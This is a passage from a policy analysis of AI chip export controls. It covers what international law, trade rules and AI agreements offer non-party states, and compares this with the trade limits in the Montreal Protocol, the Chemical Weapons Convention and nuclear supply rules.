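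Enforcement depends heavily on timing. Before delivery, the US government can withhold chips if a partner fails to invest or improve its security. After delivery, it can refuse further sales and withdraw permissions, but it cannot easily get the chips back. The partner also takes a risk, because it may have paid for a data centre in Texas before BIS decides whether to license the chips for one at home. Delivering and investing in stages reduces the risk for both sides. Humain's limited licence and G42's April 2027 deadline each give the US government a point at which it can stop.

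The UAE's terms are also difficult for another state to copy. A company in the UAE can ask BIS to add it to the approved list, but the list is only for buyers in that country. A company in Riyadh or Doha would have no such procedure to use unless its government first persuaded the United States to create one. License Exception Implemented Export Controls, described in the previous section, at least specifies which goods a government must control to qualify. Kazakhstan could station more inspectors at its borders and invite a BIS officer to work with them, but it could not match the UAE's trillion dollars of investment, and BIS has not said how much less would be enough.

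## What international law and signed AI agreements say about non-parties

In practice, a government that cannot offer what the UAE offered has no enforceable right to buy chips under international law or the AI agreements that other governments have signed. In this section, an outside state is one that has not joined the agreement in question.

### Treaties and third states

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, contains the basic rules. Under article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. An outside state takes on an obligation only if the treaty's parties intend to create it and the state explicitly accepts it in writing. Consent to a right is presumed unless the state indicates otherwise.

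If 40 states, not including Brazil, signed a treaty limiting how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, Brazil would have no duty to enforce the limit unless it agreed to in writing. This would be true even if the treaty said that "all states" must enforce it. But if the parties also meant to give every state a right to their safety research, provided it kept the research secure, Brazil could claim that right by meeting the condition, without signing anything.

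*Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, a legal commentary, traces the rule that treaties do not bind outside states without their consent to the sovereignty and independence of states, and notes that it is not absolute. Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty's rule can bind states that never joined if it becomes customary international law, which happens when enough states follow it because they regard it as law. This usually takes years of consistent practice, and no rule specific to AI has come close.

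The Vienna Convention doesn't oblige anyone to trade with an outside state. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state may end trade relations when it sees fit unless a treaty or another specific legal obligation prevents it. The parties to an AI treaty could therefore agree to sell chips only to each other. This would place no duty on a non-party such as Brazil, though Brazil might have nobody to buy from. The main obstacle would be the parties' existing commitments under trade law.

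### Trade rules and the security exception

Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and so have to follow its General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Two of the agreement's rules matter most for export controls:

- Most-favoured-nation treatment, in article I, means that if a member gives an advantage to goods going to one country, it must give the same advantage to similar goods going to every other member. This includes export formalities such as licences.
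- Article XI forbids members to restrict exports through quotas, licences or other measures, although they may tax them.

US chip controls appear to conflict with both. A German company can buy an Nvidia H200 without a licence while a Malaysian company generally can't, though both countries are WTO members. WTO panels, which judge disputes between members, have also treated a licence requirement as an export restriction when officials can refuse the licence at their discretion.

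The United States would rely on the security exception in article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The exception covers actions relating to nuclear materials, actions relating to trade in arms or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, and actions taken during war or another "emergency in international relations".

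Governments disagree about how far each WTO member may judge its own security measures. The United States maintains that the WTO cannot review a member's security decisions. In 2019 a panel rejected this view in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia about goods in transit. It held that panels can check for themselves whether one of the listed situations exists and whether the measure has a plausible connection to the security interest the member claims. Russia still won, because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine amounted to an emergency.

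In December 2022, WTO panels similarly rejected the United States' security defence of its tariffs on steel and aluminium, and of its rule that goods from Hong Kong must carry labels naming China as their origin. In the Hong Kong case, the panel decided that relations had not deteriorated enough to count as an emergency. The United States appealed, which in practice blocked the rulings. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has stopped other members from appointing new judges.

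#### China's complaint about chip controls

China brought its complaint on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings. Its commerce ministry called legal action a necessary way to defend China's interests, according to *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. The Office of the US Trade Representative's summary, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists China's claims, including breaches of most-favoured-nation treatment, the ban on export restrictions, and WTO rules on publishing trade regulations, investment, patents and services.

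China formally requested only consultations, the first stage of a dispute. If consultations fail, the complaining country can normally request a panel after 60 days. But in January 2026, more than three years after China's request, the USTR summary still listed the case as pending and showed no panel. The only entries under panel proceedings were US replies to Russia and Taiwan, which had asked to join the consultations. The United States turned Russia down because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to Taipei Times (2023). In its reply to Taiwan (USTR, 2023), the United States noted Taiwan's 26% share of global semiconductor revenue and repeated its position on national security.

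The American defence would be strongest for chips that might go to the Chinese military, because article XXI covers indirect military supply. It would be weaker for chips sold to an online shop. The United States could argue that its rivalry with China amounts to an emergency, but it has since agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, subject to a 25% tariff. A panel might doubt that a country would do this in an emergency, though the United States could answer that it still withholds its most powerful chips.

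China has not asked for a panel, probably because winning would gain it little. The United States could block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and even a final ruling would only let China retaliate with trade restrictions if the United States refused to comply. China also restricts exports of rare earths and other minerals on security grounds, so it might not want a panel to interpret the security exception narrowly.

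Malaysia or Singapore could bring a similar case against the November 2026 rule. Their argument would be stronger in some ways, because neither is an American adversary and the United States is restricting sales to them over what third parties might do with the chips. But they would face the same problem with appeals, and they would be suing a government whose licences their companies need. Trade law gives them a point to raise in negotiations, but they can't rely on it to get chips.

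### The Council of Europe convention

The most prominent treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Parties must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, but can choose how.

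#### Who can join

Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-member states that took part in drafting the treaty can sign it, under article 30 (Council of Europe, 2024). Data Phoenix lists 11 of these non-members: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay.

None of the five countries that BIS added to its licence list in November 2026 is among them, nor are China, India, South Korea or the Gulf states. Their governments can join only by invitation, which the organisation cannot issue until the convention is in force. Every party must then agree to the invitation, so a single party could keep a country out. The preamble describes the framework as "globally applicable", but most of the world's governments currently have no way to join.

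The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to its AI convention after Albania signed in June. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed in late October 2026 that only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, which the EU is not. Even if the other four came in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

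Countries such as Britain, Japan and the United States have signed the convention but are not currently bound by its main duties. US ratification would normally require the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

#### What it offers outsiders

The convention does not penalise outside states. Article 25 encourages parties to help these states follow and join the convention, and to include them in exchanges of information about the risks and benefits of AI. Both provisions are optional, so an outside state cannot demand help under either.

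Joining brings a few obligations that outsiders avoid. Parties must report within two years on what they have done, and those from outside the Council of Europe must help pay for the parties' meetings. But the convention sets up no court, and parties settle disputes with each other by negotiation or other peaceful means. Any party can leave with about three months' notice.

The convention also leaves out the activities that matter most for export controls. Parties do not have to apply it to work that protects their national security, though that work must still respect international law. National defence is outside its scope. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted by SecurityWeek, said the principles were so broad and full of caveats that they raised serious questions about whether anyone could enforce them. The broad exclusion probably made the convention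 easier for the United States and others to sign, but it means a government can't use membership to challenge a chip control justified on security grounds.

### Declarations on military AI and AI summits

Most other international texts on AI are voluntary. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) observe in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that many initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or loosely defined principles. Governments have little reason to punish outsiders for avoiding duties that the participants themselves have not accepted.

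In February 2023, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries have endorsed. They agree, among other things, to test military AI systems thoroughly, to use them within international law and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An early draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version countries endorsed in November 2023 left this out.

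The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and governments have also issued declarations at a series of general AI summits. The United States and China have made different choices about which of these texts to support:

| Declaration | Did the United States endorse it? | Did China endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
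| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Yes | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Yes | No |
| AI summit statement, Paris, 2025 | No | Yes |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | No | No |
| AI summit declaration, New Delhi, 2026 | Yes | Yes |

None of these texts contains a threat against countries that stay out. The United States refused to endorse the Paris statement and did not lose access to anything as a result, and only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña signed. Unlike participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement, endorsers do not promise to coordinate their export controls.

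The texts offer outsiders a little. Endorsers of the Political Declaration say they will promote its measures to the rest of the world. The Seoul blueprint supports training and other help for countries with less expertise in military AI. The New Delhi declaration, which nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed in February 2026, comes closest to addressing the concerns of countries that lack computing power, because it refers to a voluntary charter on widening access to basic AI resources. But the charter doesn't commit any government to license chip exports, and nine months after endorsing the declaration the United States required licences for five more countries.

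### The US–China understandings

The United States and China reached several understandings about AI at two summits in autumn 2026, but so far these are announcements, not a treaty. In September the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. It was unclear how serious an incident had to be for the channel to be used, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

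Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is uncertain because Bessent, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". An AI system that chose a target for a single drone might breach the broader version but not the narrower one. He also didn't explain whether a human must approve each action or only supervise. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was a narrower but much more definite agreement.

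On 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that officials had given no details of what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

#### What they mean for other states

Trump said the guardrails were for "the two of us", and neither government has announced a way for other states to join. Russian president Vladimir Putin also met Trump and Xi during the trip, but the three agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks. The incident channel is also bilateral. If a Chinese AI agent damaged a hospital network in Thailand, the published terms would not require China or the United States to inform the Thai government.

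Other countries could still be affected. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading AI models, so if the two governments made them build in the same safeguards, customers elsewhere would get those safeguards too, though their own governments would have had no say in the design. Other countries might also benefit from any reduction in the risk of an accident or a war, without having to accept any conditions.

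The understandings have not given China easier access to chips. BIS released its Remote Access Rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the day after the meeting Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy under licence. He also said competition between the two countries would not affect their agreement on human involvement. The US government seems to be keeping safety talks and chip sales separate, which makes it easier to continue the talks during disputes about chips. It also means that other governments shouldn't expect chips in return for similar promises.

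Trump also said that day that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad, WGCU reports, and this could affect outside states more. If Trump followed through, American cloud companies could no longer use their licence exemption in Malaysia and the other four newly listed countries, and those countries would lose their easiest source of advanced computing. The UAE's list of approved American buyers would also be much less useful.

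### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign companies

Unlike a treaty, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It can also cover a foreign company that keeps its AI system outside the EU if customers use the system's output in the EU. Neither rule depends on whether the company's government has signed an AI agreement.

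Suppose a Singaporean company offers a general-purpose model to customers in France. If training took more than 10^25 computational operations, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" (Scholefield et al.). The company must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It also needs a representative in the EU. The European Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

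This is consistent with the rule that a treaty cannot bind outside states, because the duties come from EU law and fall on a company that chose to do business in the EU. Singapore itself owes nothing. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU declared when it ratified the Council of Europe convention that it would use the Act to apply the convention's principles to private companies on its market. A Chinese developer that sells a model in Germany therefore has to follow rules that implement a convention China can't sign.

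The Singaporean company can avoid most of these duties by staying out of the EU market, but a Malaysian company that wants Nvidia's best chips faces the US licence requirement even if it never does business in the United States. The EU imposes the same main duties on French, Israeli and Chinese developers, whereas BIS treats buyers differently according to their location and ownership. This equal treatment makes the Act easier to defend under most-favoured-nation rules, although small foreign companies may struggle more with the cost of compliance than Google or Alibaba.

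The Act treats countries that have an agreement with the EU differently in only a few ways. Testing bodies in a foreign country can certify certain AI systems if that country has such an agreement. The Act also exempts foreign public authorities that use AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation, as long as they protect people's rights. Like the convention, it excludes national security, which according to EU Monitor means AI systems used exclusively for that purpose. A foreign company that sells a targeting system only to European armed forces therefore has no duties under the Act for that system.

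## What trade limits on outsiders achieved in earlier treaties

A government loses no trade by staying out of the AI agreements signed so far. But some older treaties on dangerous or polluting goods bar their members from trading those goods with outside states (those that have not joined the treaty) unless those states meet certain conditions. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) lists trade restrictions as one of the two most common ways for treaties to deal with outside states. The other is a duty to encourage them to join.

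### Why a trade limit can change who joins

When a treaty protects something that benefits every country, such as a stable climate, outsiders share the benefit without accepting the limits that members do. Economists call this free riding. In the simplest model in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015), with identical countries and no penalties, only groups of two or three are stable, however many countries there are. As a group grows, each member has to make deeper emissions cuts for the sake of the others, so leaving becomes more attractive.

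The economist Scott Barrett (1997) found in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* that the threat of trade sanctions might be enough to sustain full cooperation. The threat has to be credible, and the treaty needs a minimum participation clause, under which it takes effect only after enough countries have joined. If the threat works, members never have to restrict trade.

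#### An example with ten states

In an example with ten identical states, each state that restrains itself loses 5 units and gives every state, including itself, 1 unit. If all ten restrain themselves, each gains 10 and loses 5, for a net gain of 5. But a state that is the only one to restrain itself loses 5 and gains 1. Even if the other nine have joined the agreement, the tenth gets 9 by staying out and only 5 by joining, so no state joins.

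Now suppose members limit their trade with outsiders, which lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.8 for each member. When *k* other states have joined, a state gets *k* + 1 − 5 by joining and *k* − 0.8*k* by staying out. Joining is better when 0.8*k* is more than 4, that is, when more than five others have joined.

| Other states that have joined | Result of joining | Result of staying out, no trade limit | Staying out costs 0.8 per member | Staying out costs 0.4 per member |
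|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

The incentive grows with every new member, but it doesn't help a treaty that has only three. A minimum participation clause solves this problem. If the treaty takes effect only when seven states have ratified it, the first six can ratify without yet having to meet its terms. The seventh then chooses between a treaty that is worth 2 to it and no treaty.

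The last column shows what happens if a supplier outside the treaty replaces half of the lost trade. In that case, no state is better off joining, not even the last one outside. The limit still hurts outsiders, but less than restraint would.

The example leaves out the sales that members lose by imposing the limit. If each member loses 0.3 in sales for every state still outside, a state needs seven others in the treaty before it gains by joining, instead of six. These losses also make the threat less credible, because members may prefer to keep selling. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that punishments typically become less credible as they become more severe. He also warns that countries may see a blunt trade restriction as illegitimate and retaliate.

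Real states differ from one another, and some join a treaty and then cheat. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and exposure to environmental damage. In the model, an embargo on free riders can be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending partly on how much the groups differ.

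#### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus tested the idea with real economic data for the world, divided into 15 regions. Members of his hypothetical club set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from outsiders. He ran 44 versions, combining four carbon prices with eleven tariffs from 0% to 10%.

No region joined when the tariff was zero. With a carbon price of $12.50 or $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. A price of $50 required a tariff of about 5%. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. With medium tariffs, the $100 target led to a lower global average carbon price than the $50 target did, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. A treaty that demands too much relative to its penalty can therefore achieve less than one that demands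 less.

He also estimated whether the United States would gain by joining, assuming a $25 carbon price and that all other rich countries had joined. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Most of the change came from what it would gain by taxing goods from countries still outside the club, and a smaller part came from avoiding the tariff itself.

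In Nordhaus's model, members profit from punishing outsiders, which makes the threat credible, whereas a country that restricts chip exports gives up revenue. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and he wanted governments to amend trade law to forbid retaliation. No group of governments has tried a uniform tariff like his, so his figures illustrate how the incentives could work but don't predict how governments would react.

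### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics factories. The treaty took effect in 1989. UNEP's *Article 4*, the current text of its trade clause on the website of the UN Environment Programme, sets out several limits:

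- Parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs and of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, from non-parties from January 1990.
- They had to ban exports of these chemicals to non-parties from January 1993. The UNEP copy of the 1987 text shows that this ban at first covered only exports from developing countries.
- They also had to ban imports of listed products that contained the chemicals. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that the list included refrigerators and car air conditioners, and that this ban was due by May 1993.
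- They had to consider a further ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Experts advised in 1993 that detecting the tiny traces would cost far more than it was worth, and the parties dropped the idea.

Article 4 also allows parties to trade with a non-party if their meeting finds that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and has submitted data to show this. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, explains that a small committee examined the data first. Colombia was the first country to benefit, in 1992, judging by the list of decisions in UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol*. The parties later applied this exemption to states that had not yet ratified a 1999 amendment, including Belgium, Poland and Portugal in 2005, and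 Kenya and Ecuador in 2012. These states needed it because a party that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical.

A government could therefore keep its trade by following the treaty's rules, even without joining. This made the trade limit easier to defend as a way of protecting the ozone layer, and it gave governments with slow parliaments time to ratify.

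#### Did the trade limits bring countries in?

By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol, and today every member of the United Nations belongs to it. South Korea is the best evidence that the trade limits contributed to this growth in membership. According to the OECD, Korea made 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. Cutting off its supply would therefore not have hurt it for long. But Korea exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and a ban on goods made with CFCs would have threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined on 27 February 1992, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. The parties dropped that ban the following year, so part of the threat that seems to have persuaded Korea to join never took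 effect.

Montreal's import ban had been in force for two years when Korea joined, so Barrett slightly overstates the case when he says that members never had to impose the treaty's trade restrictions. But the export ban, which would have cut outsiders off from CFCs altogether, began only in 1993, after China, India and Korea had all become parties. He thinks governments believed the threat because a ban would also have served members' own interests, by stopping companies from moving CFC production to countries outside the treaty.

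Members also had little to lose from such a ban, because they were already closing down their CFC industries and their exporters would soon have lost sales to non-parties anyway. In the OECD's table of twenty countries and regions, the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia, all early members, accounted for about 85% of CFC and halon use in 1986. An outsider could not easily find other markets or suppliers of that size.

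For many poorer countries, money was at least as important as the trade limits. The trade clause had been in the treaty from the start, yet few developing countries joined before 1990, when the parties agreed to create a fund to cover such countries' costs. India and China had said they would not join without adequate finance. The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. Membership then rose quickly. But the start of the export ban was also approaching in those years, so the dates alone can't show whether the fund or the ban had more effect. Singapore, a trading hub, joined in January 1989, before the fund existed.

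The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the causes, but suggests that they worked in sequence. The fund brought in India and China, which left so few markets outside that almost every other country had reason to join. Early estimates of Korea's costs were much higher than the money it could expect from the fund, so finance is a weaker explanation there.

Cheap substitutes for CFCs made it easier to get states to join. DuPont, the main American producer, said in October 1986 that it could sell large quantities of alternatives within five years if the incentives were right, and many companies found that replacing CFCs cost less than they had feared. A treaty can work with a weaker trade limit when the restraint it requires costs less. In the example with ten states, if restraint cost 3 instead of 5, joining would be worthwhile once three others had joined. Even if an outside supplier halved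 the loss from staying out, joining would be worthwhile once six others had.

Developing countries that joined had ten extra years to comply, so they didn't have to cut back at once. Korea used 15% more CFCs and halons in 1994 than in 1986, and China's use nearly doubled. The funding these countries received after joining gave the other parties further leverage. Victor describes how Mauritania failed to report its data, then cooperated almost immediately when it faced losing its funding.

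*Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022), a statistical study, found that countries ratified later amendments faster when they had liberalised trade. This fits the idea that trade is useful leverage, although governments that open their markets may also be keener on treaties in general.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and now has 193 parties. Its drafters could not simply stop the trade in every chemical that a weapons maker might want, because factories use many of them to make plastics, inks and medicines. They divided the most important ones into three schedules, with different rules for sales to non-parties:

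| Schedule | Example | Sales to non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned since 1997 |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | Banned since April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, a First World War poison gas that plastics makers use | Allowed with a certificate from the importing government |

Before a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention sells a Schedule 3 chemical to a non-member, the importing government has to certify that the chemical is for peaceful use and will not be re-exported, and name the final users. The same rule applied to sales of Schedule 2 chemicals for the treaty's first three years, which gave governments time to join before those sales were banned. Members were to consider tougher rules for Schedule 3 after five years, but have not agreed on a ban.

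The rules are loosest where members would lose most from strict ones. Companies sell Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, while Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no buyers. Members also relaxed the Schedule 2 ban for consumer goods and for products with only a low concentration of the chemical.

#### The American decision and the Syrian one

The trade limits featured in the American debate over the Chemical Weapons Convention. The US chemical industry supported the convention and warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved ratification by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect. But the United States had helped to write the convention, and Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985. The $600 million figure was also the estimate of an industry that wanted ratification.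 The trade limits probably gave hesitant senators another reason to vote yes and a deadline for doing so, but this evidence does not show that they brought the United States in.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on trade with outsiders had very little effect on governments that valued chemical weapons. Syria stayed out for 16 years. It joined in September 2013 under a deal that its ally Russia helped to arrange, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. While Syria was outside the convention, German companies sold it more than 100 tonnes of chemicals that can be used to make sarin, under licences for civilian use. The sales did not break the convention's trade rules, because the chemicals were not on any of its three schedules.

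Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt links its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, and no likely loss of chemical imports would outweigh that concern. Most of the 193 members had no chemical weapons and no plan to acquire any, so the treaty required little of them beyond paperwork and inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's exemption for outsiders that comply. Taiwan cannot join the convention because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Its companies can't buy Schedule 2 chemicals from members in the normal way, however carefully Taiwan follows the rules. In such a case, the limit harms the outsider's trade but can't encourage it to join.

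### Nuclear supply

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids all other parties to acquire them. These other parties must accept safeguards (inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA) on all their nuclear material. Article III.2 forbids parties to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material involved is under safeguards.

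The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally left outsiders with easier inspection terms than members. A party had to open its whole nuclear programme to inspectors, but an outsider could buy a reactor and accept inspections of that reactor alone. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil, then outside the treaty, reactors and uranium enrichment technology that the United States did not want it to have.

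India had shown the danger a year earlier, when it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common guidelines in 1978. In 1992 its members made new supplies conditional on safeguards over all of a buyer's nuclear activities. From then on, an outside state that wanted to buy a reactor had to accept nearly the same inspections as a party to the treaty.

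#### Supply, alliances and changes of government

Supply conditions seem to have helped in some cases. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 while it was trying to buy a Canadian reactor, and Canada had pressed it to do so. But South Korea also depended on American troops for its defence, and American officials soon used that dependence to make it give up a French plant for extracting plutonium. A threat to withhold reactors might not have been enough on its own to stop a government that feared invasion.

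Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994 and gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory. It received fuel for its power stations, but also money and security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. Russia later broke its assurances by invading. Argentina and Brazil accepted inspections of their entire nuclear programmes in 1991, before suppliers adopted their new condition. By then both had replaced their military governments and begun to inspect each other's facilities. Access to nuclear supplies mattered to them, but better relations had already removed much of their reason for wanting a bomb.

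Trade limits did not stop the states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that most wanted nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built them. The limits made this slower and more expensive, especially for India, which had to develop its own reactors after Canada ended its help. Joining the treaty did not guarantee restraint either. Iraq was a party throughout the 1980s while it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme.

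#### The exemption for India

In 2005 the United States and India announced a plan to trade in civilian nuclear technology, even though India was outside the NPT and had tested weapons again in 1998. The plan needed an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted. On 6 September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India from its requirement for safeguards on all nuclear activities.

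In return, India promised to separate its civilian and military plants, place 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards by 2014, continue its moratorium on testing and bring its export controls into line with the group's guidelines. Six of the 14 reactors would have been under safeguards even without the deal. India kept its weapons and left the other eight reactors outside inspections.

Supporters of the exemption argue that India was never going to disarm to join the NPT, so the old condition achieved nothing more there. The exemption brought inspectors to eight additional reactors and rewarded a government that, unlike Pakistan's, had a good record of not sharing its technology. India has not tested a weapon since. No party has left the NPT because of the deal, and the suppliers have exempted no other country from the condition.

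Critics reply that the group gave India access to civilian nuclear technology, the main benefit of treaty membership, without requiring it to give up nuclear weapons. Other states had given up the option of nuclear weapons partly to get that access. Imported uranium could also free India's own uranium for weapons. This was a serious concern because Indian reactors were so short of fuel in 2008 that they ran at about half their capacity. They reached about 80% within four years.

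Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and did not get one. From 2009 it blocked talks on a treaty to stop the production of material for nuclear weapons, arguing that it would make India's advantage permanent. China agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, saying they were covered by a contract from before China joined the suppliers' group in 2004. Few other members accepted this, but after 2008 they were in a weaker position to object.

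The widespread collapse that some critics feared has not happened. Independent estimates suggest that India's arsenal grew from between 60 and 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in 2025, but Pakistan's grew at a similar pace without an exemption, so the deal's effect on India's weapons is hard to isolate. The deal most clearly damaged the suppliers' condition, because governments have known since 2008 that suppliers may waive it for a large, friendly country with a valuable market. China had already built reactors in Pakistan and might have built more anyway, but it could now cite India's exemption when criticized.

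Colombia received its exemption under the Montreal Protocol because it met the same limits as members, and any other state could get one in the same way. An exemption like this gives outsiders a reason to comply. India, by contrast, received its exemption without meeting the central condition, and the suppliers set no test that Pakistan could try to pass. An exemption like India's gives outsiders a reason to seek powerful allies.

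### What is different about chips

Belfield sees the concentration of the chip supply chain as an advantage for trade limits, compared with nuclear technology. A treaty that included Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States would leave outsiders few other suppliers, so the cost of staying out in the ten-state example would be closer to 0.8 than to 0.4. But concentration also means that a handful of companies and governments would bear almost the whole cost of refusing to sell. Any one of them could also defeat the limit by selling to outsiders, as West Germany partly did for nuclear technology in 1975.

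Members would also be giving up sales in a growing market. CFC producers lost sales in a market they were about to leave, and they could sell substitutes instead. Nvidia has no substitute to sell to outsiders barred from buying advanced chips. A chip treaty might therefore need to compensate suppliers as well as buyers, or allow sales to outsiders that accept inspections.

Large data centres are hard to hide, but individual chips are much harder to track. Nuclear material gives off radiation, and inspectors can find traces of it years later. CFCs end up in the air, and in 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned type were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. A smuggled chip leaves no such trace, and customers abroad can use chips remotely without importing them. Inspectors would have to check who was using a data centre and for what, which is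 closer to nuclear safeguards than to checking shipments at a border.

The effect of trade limits may depend most on whether outsiders can make the restricted good themselves. Korea could make its own CFCs, so the Montreal Protocol's threat to its exports mattered more than the threat to its supply. US chip controls mostly restrict supply. A treaty could also restrict imports of an outsider's AI services or of goods made with them, but officials would have trouble identifying those goods, as they did with circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, because a product rarely shows which model helped design it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by adding general economic sanctions to chip controls in its draft treaty.

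An outsider that learns to make a restricted good can also supply it to others. Pakistan built its own uranium centrifuges, and a network run by its leading centrifuge scientist, A. Q. Khan, then sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. If China, which already makes its own AI chips, stayed outside a treaty and began exporting them on a large scale, other outsiders would have less to lose by refusing to join. Supply limits would therefore be most useful to negotiators before that happened, or in a treaty that included China from the start.

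## What proposed AI treaties would do to non-parties

Several groups of researchers have proposed treaties that would make access to chips or markets depend on joining, or on following the same rules as members. In this section, an outside state is one that has not joined such a treaty or, where the treaty works by certification, has no certificate. Four proposals differ widely in what they would withhold from it:

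- Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement in November 2025 to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Parties would ban all training runs above 10^24 operations, and the United States and China would lead the agreement.
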